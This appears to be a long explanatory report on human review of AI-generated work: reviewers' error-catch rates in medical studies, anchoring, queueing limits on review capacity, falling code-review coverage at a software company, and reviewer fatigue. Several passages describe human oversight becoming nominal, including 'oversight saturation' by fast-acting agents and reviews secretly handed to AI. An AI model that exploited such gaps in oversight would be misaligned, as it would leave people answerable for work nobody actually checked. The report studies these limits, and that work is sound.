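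Indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In another experiment they cite, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and a visual explanation of the advice did not solve the problem. Reviewers' confidence is also a weak safeguard. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right.

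Citations can make errors harder to catch because they look like evidence that someone has already checked the answer. Chanda and colleagues point to earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in AI answers even when the researchers had picked them at random. The invented cases in *Mata* also came with citations.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to find. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) compared the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools with specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions in 100 cases, which were based on real requests for specialist advice. Depending on the system, the advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The true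 share may be lower, because the scoring often counted a step as missing if the AI had implied it without stating it. Even so, a reviewer can find every sentence of an answer correct and still approve a plan that is dangerous because of what it leaves out.

To notice an omission, the reviewer needs some idea of what the answer should contain before reading it. This may be why review seems to work much better for some medical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking a note of their own consultation can compare it with what they remember, whereas the physicians who reviewed replies to fictional patients had only the message and the draft.

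A reviewer who has no independent answer tends to check whether the draft is plausible, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it is right. The first answer a person sees also pulls their judgment towards it, an effect psychologists call "anchoring". Rosbach and colleagues found that anchoring affected even experts who had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier. The AI's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own, and its influence grew under time pressure.

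Anchoring can also affect the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, looked at a random sample of 58 cases from their trial. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered before seeing them, and in 48% when it answered afterwards. A doctor who tells the AI their theory when asking for a second opinion may therefore mostly get the same theory back.

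Independence helps only if the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The AI is thus wrong in 75 cases, and the unaided clinician would also have been wrong in 15 of them. Even a clinician who never defers to the AI could catch at most 80% of its errors. If the clinician's errors were unrelated to the AI's, both would be wrong in only about seven cases.

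The physicians who used CORA could have caught a smaller share of its errors, at most 52%, because 44 of the 92 were on questions they had already got wrong by themselves. If their errors had been unrelated to CORA's, the overlap would have been about 27, but some questions are hard for everyone. The physicians actually caught 34%. They missed more errors because they didn't know the right answer (44) than because they abandoned it (17).

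### Does a reviewer help when the AI is more accurate?

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result by correcting some of its mistakes and leaving the rest alone. Research on whether people manage this has been discouraging for a while. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, not all of it generative. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the meta-analysis as finding that the combination did better than the person or the AI alone when the person was stronger, but that adding the person made the result worse when the AI was stronger.

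In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone did far better than either group.

Everett and colleagues suspected that the physicians in that trial had not known how to use the tool, so they built a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a comment on each diagnosis. The researchers analysed results from 70 clinicians. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others recorded their own first.

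The table below adds the CORA study, for which the AI's own accuracy can be calculated from the published counts. Goh and colleagues' figures are median scores and the others are averages, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

| Study | Person without AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
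| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout with search | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The customised system closed most of the gap. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it, though with so few participants they could easily have missed a small one. When clinicians revised their own answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the most important parts, the final diagnosis and the next steps, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%).

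Clinicians who recorded their own answer first did not score better in this trial. The two groups did about equally well overall, and those who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This doesn't refute the case for independent judgement, because the AI was usually right, so being anchored to it usually helped but would hurt in the cases where it was wrong.

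In a larger and more recent comparison, Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI help improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians then left out, and they left out more than they added of their own. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's.

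*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result for an AI that reads chest X-rays. In a randomised study, the AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists by one measure of accuracy, but giving them its results did not improve their performance on average. The researchers blamed "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's results too little weight.

The mammogram study seems to show the opposite, since its radiologists gave the AI far too much weight. Both findings can be true because the underlying difficulty is telling good advice from bad. In the CORA results, when the AI contradicted physicians, they accepted 64.3% of its correct advice and resisted 64.6% of its wrong advice. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have raised both their catch rate and their false overturns.

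A little algebra shows when this matters. Assume that every caught error leads to a correct replacement and every false overturn to a wrong one, as in a multiple-choice test with two options. A reviewer then improves the result only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. With a catch rate of 60% and 2% of correct drafts rejected, the reviewer helps only while the AI is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer fixes 30 drafts and spoils 19. At 0.5%, the reviewer fixes 3 and spoils about 20.

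The CORA physicians did worse than if they had accepted every answer. They corrected 31 wrong answers but changed 67 right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, CORA would have had to be wrong more than about 24% of the time for their review to improve on its answers.

However, that comparison is a little unfair to reviewers. The physicians in these trials wrote their own answers and decided what to take from the AI, so ignoring it took no effort. Reviewers start with a finished draft, and approving it is the easy option, so they would probably reject fewer correct answers than Wu's physicians did and approve more wrong ones. None of these trials included a group who could only approve, correct or reject the AI's finished work, the comparison employers most need.

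The assumption about replacements is also too harsh for much office work. If the insurer's employee wrongly rejects a good letter and writes another, the second letter is usually right as well, and the only loss is ten minutes. Errors also differ in seriousness. Catching one case of ketoacidosis is worth a great many unnecessary rewrites, but an average score weights them much more equally.

Some doctors now argue for leaving the human reviewer out. In an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues predicted that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and prescribing. They made an exception for radiology, where they think AI has not reliably outperformed physicians. According to epocrates, two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care,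 and nearly all the underlying data come from written cases and simulations. But many of the studies tested models that are now badly out of date, which probably makes AI look worse than it is.

Written cases also put the human reviewer at a disadvantage. They give the physician and the AI the same information, so the physician can contribute only better reasoning, which is where AI has improved fastest. A family doctor reviewing a reply to a real patient may know that the patient plays down pain, or stopped taking the tablets last year without telling the clinic. An AI that has seen only the patient's message, which mentions neither, cannot take these facts into account.

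## What happens when output grows faster than the capacity to review it?

When generative AI speeds up drafting, most of the remaining work falls to the reviewer. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe employees who can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on subjects they know little about. An expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. By their account, the reviewer's share of the work on a report has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. These figures are informed impressions rather than measurements, drawn from a panel discussion for business students and conversations with organisations.

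The reversal is plausible because it can happen without any review taking longer. Suppose a report used to take 12 hours to write and three to review, an 80/20 split. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the review still takes three hours, review becomes 86% of the work. The organisation saves 11.5 hours on each report, and the reviewer's workload stays the same as long as the number of reports does.

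A writer used to finish two and a half reports in a 30-hour week. Each report took three hours to review, so one reviewer working the same hours could serve four writers. At one report every 30 minutes, the same writer produces 60 a week, which require 180 hours of review, or six reviewers. At one report every 15 minutes, the writer's output requires twelve reviewers.

Few organisations would hire six experts to check one colleague's output, and some want to employ fewer experts than they do now. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the goal was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

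### Delays near full capacity

Delays become serious well before output exceeds review capacity, the number of outputs the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose reports arrive at random and a reviewer can clear an average of 10 a week. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of weeks from a report's arrival to its clearance is 1 divided by the gap between weekly capacity and average weekly arrivals.

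| Reports arriving per week | Share of capacity used | Average time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks |

Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds 19% more reports and makes each one take four times as long to clear. The reviewer cannot save idle hours from a quiet week, and after a busy week there is almost no slack to clear the backlog. At 10 or more arrivals, the queue grows without limit. A manager who wants reviewers busy 95% of the time is therefore choosing long delays, perhaps unknowingly.

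Delays also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the share of capacity in use, *m* is the average time a task takes, and *c*² measures how much that time varies (the variance divided by the square of the average). The table above assumes *c*² is 1. If every task took the same time, *c*² would be 0 and the wait would halve.

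AI can lower the average human time per task (*m*) while raising its variability (*c*²). In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, but the check misses errors in 15% of drafts, and the resulting rework takes well over two hours on average. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, while *c*² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait is about 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, because the occasional long rework delays the tasks queued behind it.

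The result reverses when the team is busy. Once arrivals pass about 76% of what the team could handle by hand, the time saved outweighs the extra variation and AI shortens the queue. At 90%, the average wait falls from about five hours to about three.

This comparison keeps the number of tasks constant, but many organisations adopt AI to produce more. At 51 minutes per task, the team can take on only about 18% more tasks than the most it could handle by hand. Beyond that, the queue grows without limit. The numbers are illustrative, and an AI that let fewer errors through would do better on both counts.

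Congestion also changes what a sensible reviewer does. In the same model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds

*θ* / (*κ* × *K*)

where *θ* is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, *κ* is how quickly checking removes errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets out. A longer queue raises *θ* and therefore the threshold. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer now passes a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong without checking it. This reviewer is neither lazy nor afraid of a manager, and is weighing the harm from errors against the harm from delay for the whole organisation.

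### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of such an overload comes from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software set a goal of doubling engineers' output within twelve months, measured by how many of each engineer's pull requests, or proposed code changes, were merged into the company's code per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

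The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of developers who reviewed changes grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

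The remaining human review also got thinner. He and colleagues separate reviews that include a written comment from silent approvals. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to make:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
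|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person, without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People at this company did more reviewing than before, including more of the careful kind. But they could not triple the amount, and the number of changes nobody looked at grew about ninefold.

At first the company accepted delays. Through 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took longer and longer, eventually more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion. That figure then fell because the company sent fewer changes through careful review, and late in the period it began to let some through on AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers had not become faster. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before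 the growth.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the work is unlikely to have needed less attention. A reviewer may still read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and a change to one line of text may need nothing more than a silent approval.

### Did the code get worse?

He and colleagues found no sign of more faulty code in the measures available. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within one or two weeks. A company that reviewed less and saw no more faults could reasonably conclude that it had been reviewing more than it needed to.

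That conclusion may be right. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious bugs, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but their measures would miss several kinds of harm.

A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem. Security holes and wrong calculations can go unnoticed for years, and fewer people were reading the code. If the share of changes that are reverted stays flat, a company making three times as many changes still has about three times as many to undo. The follow-up measure counts only fixes by the same developer in the same code repository, so it would miss fixes made by colleagues or in other repositories. The measures also do not cover service outages or how hard the code is to maintain.

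Once developers were using AI heavily, however, they made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. He and colleagues did not have the company's records of reported bugs, so they cannot tell whether these fixes cleared a backlog of old bugs, which would be good news, or repaired new ones written by AI.

The lack of visible damage also makes the overload harder to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for human scrutiny that fails because AI agents act faster than people can follow. It warns that saturation can begin long before any particular failure gets past reviewers.

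### Open-source projects

He and colleagues studied one unusually keen company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. It counted a change as reviewed if somebody other than the change's author had formally reviewed it.

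For changes with no sign of AI use, the review rate held at about 80% throughout. For changes with traces of AI, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The big drop is among 42 accounts that used automation to get at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later. (In projects that stayed active throughout, the later figure was about 40%.)

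Review coverage therefore mostly held up outside the automated accounts, but reviews became less detailed. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for the rest. Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%, to nearly three times its earlier level. Multiplying the comment rate by output suggests that the total number of comments on a contributor's work stayed about the same or rose a little. This estimate is crude because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over nearly three times as much code.

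There are more innocent explanations for the fall in comments. AI tends to write longer code, and automated tools now catch many small faults that people used to point out. The split between AI and other changes is also unreliable. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of changes by the end and call this a minimum, so many of the "other" changes were probably AI-written too.

Findings from other research on public code differ on the direction of the trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they wrote 22% less in comments on the code, and changes took 3.5 times as long to get through review. The paper interprets this to mean that changes waited longer in the queue and then got less inspection. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also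 finds that approval of agents' code rises with a reviewer's experience, though only 65% of reviewers followed the pattern. A rising approval rate could also mean that reviewers had learned which agents to trust.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Projects seem to have merged agents' work carelessly at first and then applied their usual standards.

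In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Treating the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of review, since someone who asked for a piece of work and wants it finished is badly placed to reject it.

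### Does review have to become nominal?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns the overload into a general argument. Real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs per period, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Three conditions make a shortage permanent: people or organisations remain answerable for errors, capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit work. Under these conditions, Naito argues, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

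Hiring is a weak remedy in this argument because it doesn't compound as the load does. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with the growth for only about 2.6 years, by which time the load has also doubled (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2).

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but the software company's figures allow a rough test. Its review capacity grew to 1.5 times its former level, while the volume of changes grew to 3.1 times. If reviewers had already been fully occupied and each change still took the same time to review, the share of changes reviewed carefully should have fallen to about 48% of its former level. The share with a written human comment fell to 54% of its former level. The match is closer than one might expect, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one company and written comments are only a loose proxy for careful review.

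The assumptions hold better in some places than others. Courts clearly keep people answerable, as they did the lawyers in *Whiting*. Open submission is a realistic assumption for courts, journals and patent offices. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The assumption is less realistic for most employers. An insurer sends roughly as many letters as its customers' questions require, and the software company chose its own target. Unlike a court, an employer can ask for less output when its reviewers can't keep up.

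Compound growth is the shakiest assumption. Naito's main simulation has volume growing by 10% to 27% a year. This range is based on research in which scientists who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, but that is a one-time increase for each scientist. Once everyone has adopted the tools, output might level off and hiring might catch up, although each better generation of models could increase output again.

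It is also unclear how *L* will change. Better drafts may need less checking, and if *L* falls as fast as *V* rises, there is no overload. Naito replies that reviewers who rarely find errors check less and miss the few that remain, which fits the evidence on catch rates. Naito also argues that more output can outweigh better accuracy. If applications triple and the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. If applications tripled and the error rate fell to a tenth of its original level, harmful approvals would drop by 70%.

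An institution can keep review from becoming nominal, even under a lasting overload, by letting the queue grow. A patent office that takes six years to examine every application properly is still doing real review. In practice, though, reviewers short of time do seem to relax their standards. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The software company first let its queue grow, but gave that up within a year.

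Naito excludes work that a machine can check. Software partly falls into this category because automated tests catch some faults before a person reviews the code. The software evidence is therefore an uncertain guide to legal briefs and consultants' reports, where no test suite will flag an invented precedent. An overload could do more damage there than the flat revert rate in software suggests.

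### What gives way

When an organisation can't keep up, it can review each output less deeply, review fewer outputs, let people wait, turn work away, or let software do the checking. Most seem to end up with an unplanned mixture of these.

Depth is probably the easiest thing for reviewers to sacrifice, because a shallow approval looks the same as a careful one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and 60% said that overly large changes had become more common.

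Pressure from colleagues is part of the reason. One developer said that people waiting for a review "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and don't count the time needed to review it. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to reply.

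When output grows faster than review capacity, reviews can take longer while more changes go unreviewed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on developers' work. Between the periods of lowest and highest AI use in each organisation, the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

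Projects that depend on volunteers can restrict who submits work and how much. By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed code changes) a month on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically closes pull requests from contributors whom no maintainer has vouched for. Other projects limit how many pull requests outsiders can have open, or refuse them altogether. In October 2026, arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month, according to Naito. These rules protect reviewers' time, but they also shut out good work by newcomers.

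The last option is to stop human review altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends that AI agents take over the inspection because human capacity "does not scale", and it predicts that human review will become a formality as the queue grows. An organisation that makes this change deliberately can at least test its AI reviewer first. Often, though, reviewers hand the checking to AI themselves while everyone else still believes that a person is doing it.

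Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, were written entirely by AI. Researchers who had submitted papers had reason to expect a human expert's opinion. OpenAI has had the same problem with contractors it pays to grade its models' answers. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several of them lost their jobs in 2026 for having an AI do the grading.

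Two OpenAI researchers describe a similar drift in their own work. Daniel Selsam wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote. The other, who posts as "roon", said that staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

Having AI do part of the checking has not obviously solved the capacity problem. In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at a company that encourages experimenting with AI, 82% had used AI to review code, and most thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded people are the most likely to try it. Most kept some control, for example by using AI to understand a change or by choosing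 which of its comments to post. But 23% of those who described how they used it had let AI post its review comments automatically, without editing them.

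## What does the work do to the reviewer?

People who used to write letters, reports or code now spend more of the day reading AI output, and many find this tiring in a way that writing was not. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls this strain the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished.

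### Why checking tires people differently from making

Feigh's main point is that people generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but it is much less obvious when a check is complete. A reviewer doesn't know whether the draft contains an error, where it would be or what form it would take.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that 5% of the insurer's AI-drafted letters are wrong, and that a ten-minute reading finds the error in half of those. If the reading turns up nothing, the chance that the letter is wrong falls to about 2.6%. A second clean reading lowers it to 1.3% and a third to 0.7%. Each reading takes another ten minutes and removes less doubt than the one before, and the chance never reaches zero. (Real reviewers do worse, because someone who has missed an error once will probably miss it again.)

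A reviewer who finds an error must correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. When the check finds nothing, the reviewer has nothing to show for the time, so careful checking can feel unproductive.

Reviewers also have to work out things that an author already knows. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. With AI drafts, the colleague who sent the work may not understand it either. When Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common since AI began writing code, and 26% said less common. Agarwal and colleagues quote one practitioner who describes the extra task as "reconstructing intent" and another who calls reviewing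 5,000 lines of AI-written code after the fact "miserable".

Feigh does not claim that checking always cancels out the time AI saves. Much of her evidence comes from research on memory, baggage screening and older decision aids, so applying it to people who review AI drafts all day is an extrapolation. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) suggests direct measures of strain, such as review time per AI-generated item, but says that development tools do not yet widely record them. Most of the evidence on strain still comes from asking people how they feel.

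### Surveys and field research

The best-known survey is by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) asked 1,488 US workers at large companies whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

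Oversight was the most taxing way of using AI. The CHRO Association reports that work requiring close monitoring of AI tools was associated with up to 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These differences are modest and come from people's own ratings at one point in time.

The 14% who reported brain fry may include people who don't review AI output. The question covers any heavy use of AI, and one finance director quoted in the article was exhausted from developing ideas with it. Because the question includes the word "ever", someone who had one bad afternoon also counts the same as someone who was exhausted for months. ITPro gives rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 18% in software development, while the CHRO Association lists legal staff among the least fatigued. Lawyers have perhaps the most publicised duty to check AI output,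 so their rate might have been higher if the survey were a good measure of reviewers' strain, unless they use AI less.

BCG, which ran the study with researchers from the University of California, Riverside, sells companies advice on adopting AI. Its partner Julie Bedard recommends remedies that consultants sell, such as redesigning jobs and training staff.

Newman and colleagues asked about review itself, so their results are more useful here. Of 322 developers who had worked before AI-written code arrived, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than it used to, and 24% disagreed. They also reported less patience and focus for it, with 53% agreeing and 19% disagreeing. Across the survey, the median developer reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week, so the strain does not seem to require reviewing full time. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so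 they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the strain. But the developers were comparing how they felt now with how they remembered feeling before, and other things about their jobs may have changed too.

Field research suggests that some of the extra work is voluntary. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff on site two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Counts reports for the university that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. If people overload themselves, abolishing a quota will not be enough to protect them. However, Fortune (2026) describes the research as still in progress, and observing one company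 cannot show how hard its staff would have worked without AI.

Vendors' surveys deserve less weight. The software company Glean says workers spend an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", a figure that People Matters repeats. The survey apparently covered 6,000 office workers in the US, the UK and Australia, according to rawveg's *Botsitting*. But Glean's figure includes time spent giving an AI tool background information as well as time spent reviewing its answers. Glean also sells AI software that draws on a company's own information, so a high figure helps its sales.

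### Where the strain comes from

#### Volume and careless colleagues

The best data on what causes strain are about the volume of work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of developers felt pressured to review faster more often than they did before AI-written code, and 13% felt this less often. Reviewing affected other duties at least half the time for 28% of them. One interviewee reported that developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?"

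Some of this volume is workslop, AI-made work that looks finished but that someone else has to repair or verify. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees in September 2025. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. About 40% of it passed between colleagues of the same rank, and 18% went from staff to their managers. The Next Web (2026) reports that a third of recipients were less willing to work with the sender again.

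Patheos' *How “AI Workslop” Is Draining Modern Enterprises* reports that each incident of workslop took nearly two hours to deal with, and that the researchers estimate it costs a company of 10,000 people about $9 million a year. If 40% of staff are affected, that is $2,250 a year per affected employee, or about $188 a month. At $47 an hour, this would cover two incidents a month.

The estimate is plausible, but it depends on people's memories and their guesses about which work came from AI. Those guesses can be unreliable. One developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of 978 online posts, complained about comments that seemed to come from AI, "but I just can't prove it". Colleagues also sent each other bad reports long before ChatGPT, and the estimate leaves out the time senders saved.

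*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. *AI Debt* compares unchecked AI work to a loan that someone else often has to repay.

Reviewers do not always take carelessness as a sign of contempt. Newman and colleagues found that only 13% of developers felt, at least half the time, that an author was disrespecting their time. More developers said this feeling had become rarer since AI-written code arrived (31%) than more common (22%).

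#### Answerability and loss of craft

Most of the evidence on other causes is testimony. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) give the most detailed account in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*. They interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The table shows how many people in each role raised each problem at least once.

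| Problem | Software engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about answering for AI's work | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of professional identity | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavier mental load | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The tens are less dramatic than they look, because everyone had volunteered and the interviewer asked directly about concerns, skills and the experience of being responsible for code they had not written. An engineer who mentioned a problem in passing also counts as much as one who could not sleep. The contrast between roles is more informative because everyone worked for the same company, although three testers is a very small sample.

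Feigh notes that in 1985 David Woods, another cognitive engineer, had already described the problem of answering for work that one did not fully control. At the Danish company, this responsibility created extra work. One engineer checked AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and another said the job "would be a lot faster" if the engineers were not responsible for the code. A third said of the change, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong."

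Management made this worse by grading staff on a five-level scale of "AI maturity" before giving them clear rules on what they could use AI for. So employees felt pressure to give AI more work but were unsure whether they would get into trouble for it.

Other engineers missed the part of the job they had enjoyed. One had always thought of himself as someone who writes code, and now called himself "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". The testers rarely mentioned this loss, probably because checking had always been their job.

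*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted programming and found that those who read AI's code more carefully were less likely to feel that their ownership of it had weakened (a correlation of −0.46). Careful reading may help people feel that the work is theirs, but it is just as possible that people who already feel that way read more carefully.

#### Monotony

Monotony has the weakest evidence of any proposed cause of stress. A test manager in Denmark feared that her profession would become "really boring", and one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees suddenly "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". The Association for Business Psychology's *The Human-in-the-Loop Experience* describes a "vigilance paradox" in which attention fades while responsibility stays the same, but offers no data on how common this is. The experiments on rare errors measured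 what people missed but not how unhappy they were.

### Will there be enough reviewers?

Tate and Yang fear that the strain could become self-reinforcing. Overloaded experts resign, and the junior colleagues who replace them trust AI more and sign off its output quickly. Meanwhile, companies dismiss juniors or hire fewer of them, so fewer people learn enough to become experts.

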